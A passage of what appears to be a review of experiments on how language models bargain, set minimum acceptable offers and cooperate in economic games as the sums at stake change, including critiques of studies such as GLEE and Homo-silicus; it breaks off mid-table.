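Gemma's steep decline also comes from a jump. When advising a person playing against another person, it seems to have recommended accepting no less than half of a $10 stake, but as little as 1% of any larger one. Someone who followed this advice would refuse $4 out of $10 and accept $1 out of $100. A sensible responder who refused the first offer would also refuse the second, which is both less money and a less equal split. People who find large sums hard to refuse might accept a smaller percentage of a larger stake, but Gemma's recommended minimum also fell in dollars, from $5 to $1, when the stake rose from $10 to $100.

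### Discarded answers and an ambiguous scale

The slopes for DeepSeek and small Llama are less reliable than the others because so many of their answers are missing. DeepSeek has about half as many usable answers as Gemma, and small Llama has fewer still. Araujo and Uhlig kept only complete and consistent replies within a length limit of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for DeepSeek and 200 for the other models. They don't report how many replies they discarded for each reason. If a model wrote longer replies to harder questions, the limit would have removed a larger share of its replies to those questions.

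DeepSeek has no usable answers for one of the four kinds of prompt, probably the one asking it to advise a person facing an AI. The regression alone doesn't show which kind is missing, but the estimates of lost earnings also omit DeepSeek when an AI makes an offer to a person. When small Llama plays for itself against a person, the coefficients make sense only if all its usable answers were at $1,000, where it demanded half.

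These gaps affect the overall slopes because the mix of prompts differs between stakes. With the kind of prompt held constant in the regression, DeepSeek's slope shrinks from −6.6 to −5.6 and small Llama's from −4.9 to −3.9.

The answer format also makes an answer of 0.01 ambiguous. The prompt calls for a share of the amount, and a standing instruction requires a number between 0 and 1, so 0.01 should mean 1%. But a model might also write 0.01 to mean one cent, as a way of accepting any positive offer. If Gemma did this when advising people about $100 or more, its minimum was effectively zero at those stakes, and the drop from demanding half of $10 was even more abrupt. The models' written reasons could settle this, because an answer meant as one cent would probably be explained that way.

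### Other measurements of what models will accept

Gu repeated the experiment with five chatbots and collected 8,532 minimums. The minimum share fell significantly as the stake rose for all five. Gu interprets this as rational behaviour consistent with expected-utility theory, but that interpretation holds only if the chatbots' utility depends on something besides money. A responder that maximised only money would already set its minimum near zero at $10, leaving almost no room to lower it at higher stakes.

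Gu also found that all five chatbots demanded 11 to 26 percentage points more when acting for a person. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, five of the six models demanded less when acting for a person, and the small Llama model demanded more. The two studies' results are therefore more alike on how minimum demands change with the stake than on how they change when a model acts for a person.

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's Gemma-7B play with totals from 2 to 10 units. Offers were in whole units, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times. The lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time was close to one unit, so they conclude that it accepts any positive offer. When they gave the players a gender, this threshold averaged about 1.5 units.

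The largest total in this experiment is only five times the smallest, and the researchers don't report the threshold for each total, so the results can't show how the model would respond to large stakes. Using whole units also limits what the threshold can measure, because accepting one unit means accepting 10% of a total of 10 but an equal split of a total of 2.

Corazzini and colleagues also estimate how much the responder dislikes getting less than the other player. In their formula, a responder who gets x when the other player gets y values the deal at x − α(y − x), and they estimate α at about 0.454. A responder with that α would refuse one unit out of 5, because it would value the deal at 1 − 0.454 × 3, which is negative. It would also refuse one unit of any larger total. So either the model's threshold was higher for the larger totals, or a single α doesn't describe its choices. Separate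 thresholds for each total would show which explanation is right.

In other experiments, models state a minimum at only one stake. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural tests for AI models, the responder names the smallest amount it would accept out of $100. Wang and colleagues also used $100. Their behavioural games included the ultimatum game, and in about half of the games, all four models answered differently when given a list of options than when answering freely. Comparisons of minimums across stakes therefore need to use the same answer format at every stake.

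### Claiming shares at the same time

In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously claim shares of a total. If the claims add up to no more than the total, each player gets what they claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. Each claim is binding, so a player cannot change it after seeing the other's.

The stake multiplies every possible payoff here too, so a player who wants the highest average payoff should claim the same share at every stake, unless the share the other player claims changes with the stake. A cautious player with outside savings might claim a smaller share of a larger total.

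*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games, including this one. The players divided 100 tokens. Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41% on average, and OpenAI's newest models claimed more. When models played against each other, their average claims ranged from 32% to 51%.

These are mostly cautious claims. Two players who each claim 41 tokens leave 18 unclaimed, and two who each claim 32 leave 36. At the high end of the range, two players who each claim 51 get nothing. Claiming less than half makes sense for a player who isn't sure the other will stop at half, but neither player gets the unclaimed tokens.

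The total was always 100 tokens, with no stated value in money, so the results don't show how claims change with the stake. The claims were also less final than in a one-round game, because most of the 38 games ran for ten rounds with the full history visible, and a player who claimed too much in one round could claim less in the next.

The models also faced different opponents. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play each other, with five trials for each pair in each game. Nine more advanced models played only against fixed, programmed strategies, with one trial for each. Anthropic's range of 32% to 41% covers models from both groups, so some of the spread may reflect the difference in opponents.

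Affonso reports that models which cooperate more in other games don't claim less in this one, citing a model that cooperates 70% of the time. The evidence is the range of claims in games between models. But only Anthropic's four advanced models cooperated about that often, and none of them played in those games. The most cooperative model that did play cooperated 57% of the time. The finding may still hold for the other models, but this evidence doesn't cover the most cooperative ones.

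### Raising the cost of a collision

The same comparison includes two versions of chicken, a game in which each player chooses whether to swerve or go straight. A player who goes straight does best if the other swerves, but if both go straight, they collide and both do worst. In the second version, the only change is that the penalty for a collision is larger. Affonso describes this version as a high-stakes game that tests whether higher stakes affect risk-taking.

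Raising one penalty is not the same as multiplying every payoff. Let g be what a player gains by going straight instead of swerving when the other player swerves. Let c be what they lose by going straight instead of swerving when the other player goes straight. Going straight is better on average if the chance that the other player goes straight is below

g / (g + c).

Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies both g and c by ten and leaves this limit unchanged. Raising only the collision cost increases c and lowers the limit. The table shows this with invented payoffs.

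| Version | Both swerve | One goes straight, one swerves | Collision | Go straight if the other's chance of doing so is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $3 each | $5 and $1 | lose $3 each | 33% |
| Every payoff multiplied by ten | $30 each | $50 and $10 | lose $30 each | 33% |
| Only the collision multiplied by ten | $3 each | $5 and $1 | lose $30 each | 6% |

In the original version, g is $2 and c is $4. In the third version, only the collision cost grows, and c is $31. A player who thought the other had a 20% chance of going straight should go straight in the first two versions and swerve in the third. If a model swerved more often in the third version, it would be responding sensibly to the higher collision cost, so the result wouldn't show that large sums in themselves make the model cautious.

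Raising the total in the ultimatum game does multiply every payoff by the same factor, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing whatever the total. A fixed fine for failed deals would work like the collision cost. Payoffs also don't scale together for a player who cares about total wealth if their savings stay fixed while the stake grows, as in the rupee experiment.

Affonso reports a single risk-taking figure for each model, the proportion of rounds in which it went straight, without separating ordinary chicken from the version with a larger collision penalty. This figure was below 9% for 20 of the 25 models. If both versions count equally, those models went straight in fewer than 18% of rounds even in ordinary chicken, so a larger penalty could hardly have made them more cautious.

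Swerving nearly every time isn't necessarily prudent either, because against an opponent who goes straight in 9% of rounds, going straight earns more on average unless c is more than about ten times g. Affonso doesn't state the payoffs for either version, so it is unclear whether the models were avoiding a bad risk or giving up a higher average payoff. He suggests that training may discourage extreme answers, but the experiment doesn't test this.

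### Choosing whether to be bound

In all these games, the rules decide whether a position is final. None of the experiments varies the sum of money while letting a model choose between committing itself and staying flexible. Commitment is useful in bargaining when the other player sees it before choosing. In chicken, a player who visibly locked the steering wheel first would leave the other to choose between swerving and crashing. When both choose at once, neither can see and respond to the other's decision to go straight. Similarly, a hidden minimum in the ultimatum game can't influence the offer, because the proposer doesn't see it.

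The existing results therefore can't show whether models become more or less willing to commit themselves when more money is at stake, or whether they understand what commitment is for. An experimenter could test both by letting the responder choose between announcing a final minimum and waiting for the offer, once with a total of $10 and once with $10,000. A responder who wants the highest average payoff and expects proposers to react the same way at both totals should make the same choice each time. A cautious responder might announce a minimum at $10 but wait at $10,000.

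The experimenter could also ask the model for its minimum twice, telling it once that the proposer will see the minimum before making an offer and once that the proposer won't. A responder that cares only about money should demand a substantial share in the first case, if it expects the proposer to adjust the offer to the minimum, and almost nothing in the second. If a model demanded half both times, its minimum would reflect an idea of fairness or a stock answer rather than an attempt to get a better offer.

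## Concessions in negotiations over small and large sums

Players who haggle can revise their offers, unlike proposers in an ultimatum game. In alternating-offers bargaining, players take turns proposing a price until someone accepts, walks away or runs out of time. A player who opens too greedily can still concede, which means moving from their previous offer towards the other side's position. The sum at stake could therefore affect players' opening offers, how fast they concede and where they settle.

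A seller's reservation price, s, is the least they will accept, and a buyer's reservation price, b, is the most they will pay. If s is below b, any price between them leaves both players better off. This range is the bargaining zone, and its width, b − s, is the surplus the two players divide. If they agree on a price p, the seller's share of the surplus is (p − s)/(b − s) and the buyer gets the rest.

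*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a negotiation over a used laptop. The table shows that negotiation and the same one with every figure multiplied by 100.

| Step | Laptop | Everything × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's reservation price | $900 | $90,000 |
| Buyer's reservation price | $1,200 | $120,000 |
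| Seller asks | $1,400 | $140,000 |
| Buyer offers | $950 | $95,000 |
| Seller asks | $1,150 | $115,000 |
| Buyer offers, seller accepts | $1,050 | $105,000 |

Each player gains $150 from the laptop, or half of the $300 surplus. In the larger deal each gains $15,000, which is also half.

Bergemann and colleagues measure a concession as a fraction of what the player could still give up. For a seller who moves from p₁ to p₂, the concession rate is

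(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − s).

The laptop seller lowers its price by $250 when it is $500 above its reservation price, a concession rate of 50%. The buyer raises its offer by $100 out of a possible $250, a rate of 40%. Both rates are the same in the larger deal. If the seller in that deal started at $140,000 and still came down $250 at a time, its first concession would cover only 0.5% of the distance to its reservation price, and it would need 80 steps to reach the most the buyer could pay.

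They divide a seller's opening price by the seller's reservation price, which gives 1.56 in both columns. This ratio allows comparisons between sums, but it also depends on how wide the bargaining zone is. In *LLM Rationalis?*, another test of bargaining by language models, the zone runs from $225,000 to $235,000, so a seller who opened at $235,000 would be asking for the entire surplus with a ratio of only 1.04. The laptop seller would have to open at 1.33 times its reservation price to ask for the entire surplus. Neither *LLM Rationalis?* nor AgoraBench, a benchmark that reports opening prices, varies the sum by orders of magnitude, so they aren't evidence about larger stakes.

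### Reasons to haggle differently over more money

Players who bargain by alternating offers usually have some reason to settle early. In the standard model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, money loses value with each round of delay. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a sum M, and a round's delay reduces the value of Alice's money to a fraction δ_A of what it was, and of Bob's to δ_B. Let x be the share Alice claims when it is her turn to propose, and y the share Bob claims on his turn. Each should leave the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

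M(1 − x) = δ_B My and M(1 − y) = δ_A Mx.

M cancels from both equations, and solving them gives

x = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B).

If Alice and Bob each lose 10% per round, Alice claims 53% of the money. If she loses 5% and Bob loses 20%, she claims 83%. Her share depends heavily on how patient each of them is and is the same for any sum.

This result depends on delay costing a percentage of the sum. If each round of haggling instead takes a fixed amount of time or effort, more rounds are worthwhile for larger sums. A buyer who expects another round to bring the price down by 2% would save $2 on a $100 item and $200 on a $10,000 one. If the round takes $5 worth of the buyer's time, it is worthwhile only for the $10,000 item. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which people bargained differently over cheap and expensive items, and attribute the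 difference to the fixed time and effort of haggling. A language model in the experiments below loses nothing by spending time on another round, so it has no such reason to haggle longer over a larger sum. A cautious player with fixed savings might still concede faster when more is at stake, as in the ultimatum game.

### GLEE's three sums

The largest experiment that varies the sum in repeated bargaining is GLEE, short for Games in Language-based Economic Environments. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, had 13 models from six companies play each other in more than 80,000 games. The models include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two of the three types of game involve haggling:

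- In bargaining, Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to divide a sum M, and each player's money loses between nothing and 20% of its value per round.
- In negotiation, Alice owns a product and they take turns naming a price for it, with no cost of delay.

In both games the stated stake, M, is $100, $10,000 or $1,000,000. A bargaining prompt gives the sum and the percentage of its value that each player's money loses to "inflation" each round. In some games the players can send messages with their offers.

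The negotiation game sets each player's valuation at 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 times M. For example, a seller with a factor of 0.8 and a buyer with 1.2 have a bargaining zone of $80 to $120 at the lowest stake and $800,000 to $1,200,000 at the highest. The zone grows in proportion to the stake, so a player who makes the same offers relative to the stake should get the same share of the surplus at every stake. However, the printed numbers also grow with the stake, as they do in the rupee prompts.

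Shapira and colleagues also crossed the three sums with every combination of the other settings, which gives 128 versions of the bargaining game and 192 of the negotiation game at each sum. Differences in other settings, such as the players' patience, therefore shouldn't distort comparisons between sums, although each pair of models played only some of the versions.

### The missing estimate

Shapira and colleagues write that it is "evident" that the amount of money matters for both people and language models, but they report no estimate of how much it matters.

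For each type of game, GLEE fits four regressions, which predict fairness, efficiency, Alice's gain and Bob's gain. Each regression includes the sum at stake, with $10,000 as the baseline and separate coefficients for $100 and $1,000,000. The published tables show the effects of the time limit, the information players have, whether they can send messages, and which model is playing, but not the coefficients for the sum. GLEE therefore has no published figure for how the sum affects any of the four outcomes.

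The data and code are public, so other researchers could calculate the missing figures. Separate coefficients can show a rise followed by a fall, unlike the single slope that Polachek and colleagues fitted. But each coefficient averages over all 13 models, so opposite changes in different models could cancel out unless the analysis estimated the effect for each model.

The fairness score would also need care. In bargaining, it is

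1 − 4(p − ½)²,

where p is Alice's share. An even split scores 1, a 70/30 split scores 0.84 and a 90/10 split scores 0.36. A game that ends without a deal also scores 1, on the grounds that both players get the same amount. If a larger sum made players so stubborn that more deals failed, the average fairness score could rise. Efficiency would fall in that case, so the two scores have to be read together.

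GLEE may also contain few concessions for its size. It includes 33,700 bargaining games, with 45,800 messages. Half the versions of the game allowed messages. If half the games played did too, and every offer came with a message, players made fewer than three offers per game on average. After three offers, Alice has had one chance to concede and Bob has had none. The data are therefore better suited to studying opening offers and final divisions than long series of concessions.

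### People who bargained over a million dollars for cents

Shapira and colleagues also recruited 3,405 people online, who all played against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Unlike the models, they earned real money, at a base rate of $6 an hour plus a bonus that depended on how well they did. The average bonus was $3 an hour when the stated sum was $100, $6 when it was $10,000 and $9 when it was $1,000,000.

The stated stake therefore grew ten-thousandfold while the average bonus only tripled. One instruction screen, for a $10,000 bargaining game, lists the average bonus as 15 cents. At the same ratio, it would be 7.5 cents for a $100 game and 22.5 cents for a $1,000,000 game of equal length. Any difference in how people bargained over $1,000,000 would reflect the combined effect of a much larger number on the screen and a few more cents, not how they would treat $1,000,000 of real money.

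People also seemed to respond to opening offers more than the model did. The correlation between the opening offer and the opener's final payoff was 0.63 when the model opened and a person responded, and 0.18 when the roles were reversed. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to judge later figures by the first one mentioned.

This correlation reflects acceptances as well as any anchoring, because accepting an opening offer automatically makes the payoff equal to the offer. If people accepted more openings than Gemini did, their correlation would be higher even if the openings didn't influence their counteroffers. Looking only at games in which the responder rejected the opening would reduce this problem. The researchers give one correlation for all three sums together, so we can't tell from it whether anchoring was stronger when more money was at stake.

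### Later uses of the GLEE data

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses GLEE's games to estimate what players would earn if they could choose which model to use, not how a given model responds to the amount of money at stake.

In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) describe an agent they built for a competition based on GLEE. The agent follows fixed rules and doesn't call a language model while playing. It bases its demands partly on bargaining theory and partly on what earlier players earned in the same version of the game. When the earlier results don't cover a version, it demands between 52% and 70% of the sum, whether the sum is $100 or $1,000,000.

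To choose these limits, Srivastava and Aqlan grouped the original GLEE results by the size of the sum and other settings, which gives some indirect evidence about play at different sums. In 95% of the groups, at least nine out of ten payoffs were no more than 70% of the sum. If the groups are evenly spread over the three sums, this must hold for at least 85% of the groups at each sum, even if all the exceptions occurred at the same one. So players rarely took more than 70% of the money, even when dividing $1,000,000. Their typical share could still have differed by several percentage points between sums.

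The researchers also modelled the lowest share that the agent's opponents would accept. These opponents included people, other agents and programs run by the organisers. The model uses the order of magnitude of the sum and other details, such as how patient the opponent is. It predicts acceptance better than a model without any of these details, but this comparison doesn't show whether the sum itself contributed to the improvement.

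Srivastava and Aqlan report that, in one kind of game, the typical threshold was higher for more patient opponents. It was 28% for opponents whose money lost 20% of its value per round, and 51% to 52% for those whose money kept its full value. The researchers note that theory predicts a steeper rise.

The agent's developers tested changes to it by replaying its games and comparing its payoffs with the original GLEE results in 256 groups, which is the number of combinations of role and settings if the sum is ignored. The comparison therefore seems to treat the same percentage of $100 and of $1,000,000 as equally good. This is a sensible way to score a competition, but it can't show whether the amount at stake affects the results.

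### Surplus shares for cheap and expensive goods

Bergemann and colleagues report results for different price levels. They had five models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3) haggle over products listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The 25 pairings and 600 listings produced 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds. The results below come from the 400 listings in which the players had a bargaining zone.

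The simulator keeps binding offers separate from players' messages, so it is always clear what a player has offered. Players don't know each other's reservation prices but can look up the item's historical high and low prices.

The researchers then sorted the negotiations into five equal tiers by reservation price, using the buyer's price for buyers' results and the seller's price for sellers' results. The table shows each model's average percentage share of the surplus in completed deals.

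| Role and model | Lowest tier | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer: o3 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 43.8 |
| Buyer: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 41.6 |
| Buyer: GPT-4.1 | 26.1 | 34.1 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 |
| Buyer: DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 35.9 | 38.0 | 33.6 | 36.3 |
| Buyer: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.7 | 23.0 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 29.5 |
| Seller: o3 | 79.3 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 75.3 | 78.7 |
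| Seller: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Seller: GPT-4.1 | 59.7 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| Seller: DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 46.3 | 44.9 |
| Seller: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 61.4 |

As a buyer, o3 keeps 44% to 50% of the surplus in every reservation-price tier. As reservation prices increase, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rises from 17% to 30%, while DeepSeek-V3's share as a seller falls from 55% to 45%. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that strong models adjust their bargaining in proportion to an item's value, and that weak models do well only when a wide bargaining zone makes up for their mistakes.

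Failed deals don't explain these changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 87.5% of its purchases in the lowest tier and 89.5% in the highest. Multiplying its surplus shares by these rates gives about 15% and 26% of the available surplus. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3's share as a seller falls from about 50% to 42%.

### Why the tiers don't isolate the price

In these data, expensive goods also tend to have wider bargaining zones. Many of the zones are wider relative to the price as well as in dollars, because of how Bergemann and colleagues chose the reservation prices. If the zones were wider only in dollars, as in GLEE, a proportional bargainer would still get the same share.

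For a Craigslist item listed at $200, the researchers use $200 as the high price and half of that, $100, as the low price. They draw the seller's reservation price at random from 60% to 90% of the low price, so it averages $75. They draw the buyer's from a much wider range, $40 to $210. A buyer who draws $100 faces an average zone of $25, or 25% of the buyer's reservation price. For a buyer who draws $200, the average zone is $125, or 62.5%. Sorting by the buyer's reservation price tends to put these two negotiations in different tiers, although the item is the same.

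This can raise the surplus share of a buyer that ignores the stakes. Suppose the seller accepts $75 or more and the final price is always $95. A buyer with a reservation price of $100 keeps $5 of the $25 surplus, or 20%, while one with a reservation price of $200 keeps $105 of $125, or 84%. A buyer whose price depends on the listing and not on its own limit would therefore appear to improve in the higher tiers. This may be part of what happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

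For sellers, the random draw has the opposite effect, because a higher reservation price narrows the zone. Suppose the buyer will pay up to $140 and the price always ends up at $110. A seller who needs at least $60 keeps $50 of an $80 surplus, or 62.5%. A seller who needs at least $90 keeps $20 of a $50 surplus, or 40%. DeepSeek-V3's share could have declined partly because its prices followed the market rather than its own costs.

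How much of the pattern this explains depends on how widely the items' prices vary. Bergemann and colleagues mention $20 and $2,000 as examples. If most prices are spread over a range that wide, the tiers mainly separate cheap items from expensive ones, and chance matters less.

The source of the listing also affects the zone. An Amazon hair dryer in the data has a historical low of $365.49 and a high of $429.99. If a buyer draws the highest possible reservation price for it, the zone averages 37% of that price. For a Craigslist item listed at $429.99, the figure is 64%, because the researchers set its low price at half the listing price. If Craigslist supplied a larger share of the expensive items than of the cheaper ones, the expensive items would have wider zones for this reason too.

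Bergemann and colleagues say in their methods that they sorted items by the midpoint of their historical prices, but their results use reservation prices. Sorting by the midpoint would have removed the effect of the random draw. Comparing zones of the same relative width would be even better.

### Opening prices and the choice of opponent

A player's share of the surplus depends partly on its opponent, so its average share can stay steady even when its share against particular opponents changes. The next table shows how many percentage points each buyer's share changed between the lowest and highest tiers against each seller.

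| Buyer | Seller: o3 | Seller: GPT-4.1 | Seller: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seller: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Seller: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +1.2 | −2.4 | +0.6 | −14.3 | +11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.9 | −8.8 | +1.2 | −7.6 | +13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +10.4 | +10.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.1 | +0.3 | +8.0 | +1.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11.5 | +8.3 | +12.1 | +2.2 | +29.8 |

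The o3 buyer appears consistent partly because its 14-point fall against Gemini 2.5 Flash and its 12-point rise against DeepSeek-V3 nearly cancel out. All five buyers improved most against DeepSeek-V3, and nearly half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rise comes from its games against that model. Each of these figures compares two groups of about 80 negotiations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

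Opening prices may explain this. On average, DeepSeek-V3 opened at 1.97 times its reservation price, the lowest ratio of the five sellers, and o3 opened at 3.04 times, by far the highest. For the $200 Craigslist item with a seller's reservation price of $75, these ratios give openings of about $148 and $228. A buyer with a reservation price of $200 who accepted DeepSeek-V3's first price would keep 42% of the surplus. No buyer could profitably accept o3's first price, because the highest buyer reservation price for this item is $210.

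A buyer with a high reservation price may get a low price from DeepSeek-V3 without negotiating well, but o3's higher opening price prevents this. This difference could arise even if neither seller treats large sums differently from small ones.

The opening price also affects how we should interpret concession rates. As a seller, o3 gives up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other model, while DeepSeek-V3 gives up 50%. But o3 opens so much higher that, on the same item, its first concession at that rate would lower its price only to about $144, slightly below DeepSeek-V3's opening price. DeepSeek-V3's first concession would lower its price to $111.

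Buyers that conceded faster tended to get worse results. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining margin per round and kept 24% of the surplus on average, while o3 gave up 47% and kept 47%. The models differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't establish that the opening price or the concession rate caused the result. A controlled test would use one model and change only its opening price.

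The prompt also told every model to open aggressively and to shrink its concessions over time. The high openings therefore show how each model applied this advice, and may not show how it would bargain without it.

Bergemann and colleagues say that strong models scale their openings and concessions to an item's value. For each tier, they report surplus shares, completed deals and deals that violated a reservation price, but they report opening ratios and concession rates only for all tiers together. Proportional bargaining would produce a steady surplus share, but the o3 results show that changes that cancel out can also produce one. Calculating the opening ratio and concession rate for each tier would test the claim directly.

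### Training away the difference between tiers

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, first to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model negotiated with GPT-4.1 and received rewards for valid moves, consistent offers and a larger share of the surplus.

The next table shows the gap between the buyer's best and worst tiers, in percentage points of surplus share. The seller was OpenAI's o3-mini, which neither model had trained against.

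| Buyer | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5 | 8.8 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 |

The researchers tested every stage on the same listings, so differences in the goods can't explain why the gap shrank and grew again. In the lowest tier, Qwen3-8B kept 1.8% of the surplus before training and 31.5% after imitation. Bergemann and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value.

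Some of the improvement could come from refusing bad deals, since the surplus shares exclude failed negotiations. After imitation, the share of purchases from o3-mini that Qwen3-14B completed fell from 95% to 64%. But Qwen3-8B's completion rate rose from 67% to 79%, so greater selectivity alone is less likely to explain its results.

Reinforcement learning brought the gap back because players got no surplus reward for walking away, even when the only deal on offer was bad. A buyer who accepted a small share therefore always got a higher reward than one who held out and failed. Qwen3-14B again completed 94% of its purchases from o3-mini, and its average surplus share fell from 37% to 13%, the same as before training.

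## A prisoner's dilemma with every payoff multiplied

In a bargaining game, a player can often justify treating a larger sum differently, because the best offer depends on what the other side will accept. This is much harder to justify in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, each player has X yen and can keep the money or send it to the other player, who then receives twice as much. The table shows what the first player earns.

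| First player's choice | Other player sends | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sends (cooperates) | 2X | 0 |
| Keeps (defects) | 3X | X |

Keeping the money earns a player X yen more than sending it, whatever the other player does. A player who cares only about its own money therefore keeps it at every stake, however cautious the player is. Yet each player gets 2X yen if both send their money, compared with X if both keep it.

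Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which choice earns a player more, so a player who cares only about their own money should choose the same way at every stake. A player with other motives might still respond. Suppose sending the money gives a person satisfaction worth 150 yen to them. They would send 100 yen but keep 200, so they would cooperate less as the stake grew. Someone who valued each yen the other player gets at a fixed fraction of their own would make the same choice at every stake. It is harder to think of a motive that would make a person cooperate more in a single round as the cost of cooperating grows.

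### Playing for 100 to 400 yen

Yamagishi and colleagues found the declining pattern in 2016 among 162 Japanese students. Each student played 30 anonymous one-round games, ten at each of 100, 200 and 400 yen, in random order and without learning the results. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) repeated this experiment with language models in *Homo-silicus*. They note that the stake had no effect when different people played for different amounts, so the students may have been responding to the contrast between the three sums.

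Other human evidence is mixed. A 1968 experiment with 216 people found more defection at larger stakes. Contestants on two television shows, *Friend or Foe?* and *Golden Balls*, faced a similar choice over a prize. One analysis of *Friend or Foe?* found no important effect of the prize's size, while two analyses of *Golden Balls* found less cooperation over larger prizes. Neither show is quite a prisoner's dilemma, because a contestant whose partner defects gets nothing whether they cooperate or defect.

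Polachek and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told the model to imagine being a Japanese college student and to answer with a single letter. Each conversation contained three games, one at each stake, and the researchers ran 400 conversations per model, using four orders of the stakes. They repeated the experiment with a second wording, which called the options "Strategy A" and "Strategy B". The prompts spelled out every payoff because the models had got them wrong in earlier trials.

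The table gives the percentage of replies that cooperated. The figures come from an earlier version without DeepSeek-R1, *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024).

| Model | Wording | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Send or keep | 53 | 60 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strategy A or B | 49 | 58 or 80 | 47 |
| GPT-4 | Send or keep | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | Strategy A or B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
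| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Send or keep | 57 | 60 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Strategy A or B | 56 | 58 | 60 |

One figure is uncertain because the published percentage, 79.78%, doesn't match the published counts of 217 out of 372 replies, which give 58%. A total of 272 replies would give 79.78%, so one digit is probably wrong.

The students cooperated less as the stake grew, but none of the models showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 almost always kept the money, as a player who cares only about its own earnings would. With the first wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated more at 400 yen than at 100, an increase that is hard to justify.

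The order of the games may explain this rise. For every model except DeepSeek-R1, cooperation was highest in the first game of a conversation and lowest in the third, whatever the stakes. These models therefore seemed to cooperate less over larger sums, as people do, when the stakes increased from game to game, and more over larger sums when the stakes decreased.

Using four orders doesn't fully remove the problem. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the cooperation rates in the first, second and third games, and suppose that the stake itself has no effect. In the four orders, 100 yen came first twice and last twice, while 200 and 400 yen each came first once, second twice and last once. With equal numbers of conversations in each order, the average at 100 yen would be

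(p₁ + p₃)/2,

and the average at both 200 and 400 yen would be

(p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃)/4.

If cooperation fell a little from the first game to the second and a lot from the second to the third, average cooperation would be lower at 100 yen than at the two larger stakes. The remaining rise from 200 to 400 yen is about 4 percentage points for both models, which is small enough to be chance. So the order of the games could explain the whole pattern.

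### Penalties from a hundredth to a thousand times the baseline

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, a 100,000-fold range. The payoffs are penalties to be minimised, not money. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation in which each of two players chooses an option and receives a penalty. The table shows the penalties at three of the ten scales, with 1 as the baseline.

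| Outcome | Scale 0.1 | Scale 1 | Scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.2 each | 2 each | 20 each |
| Both defect | 0.6 each | 6 each | 60 each |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 0 for the defector, 1 for the cooperator | 0 and 10 | 0 and 100 |

At the baseline, defecting lowers a player's penalty from 2 to 0 if the other player cooperates and from 10 to 6 if the other player defects. Defecting is better either way, as in the yen game.

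Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number from the start. Repetition can give a player a reason to cooperate, because the other player may reward cooperation or punish defection in later rounds. But if a player wants the lowest expected total penalty, multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change how it should weigh a gain now against a loss later.

The penalties also have no currency attached, and each game uses only one scale. Unlike $10,000, which is recognizably a lot of money, a penalty of 0.6 can't be compared with other penalties outside the game, so it gives a model little indication that the stakes are low.

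Han and colleagues tested five models, each playing against itself. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games. The next table shows how often each model cooperated, averaged over languages and personas.

| Scale | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 |
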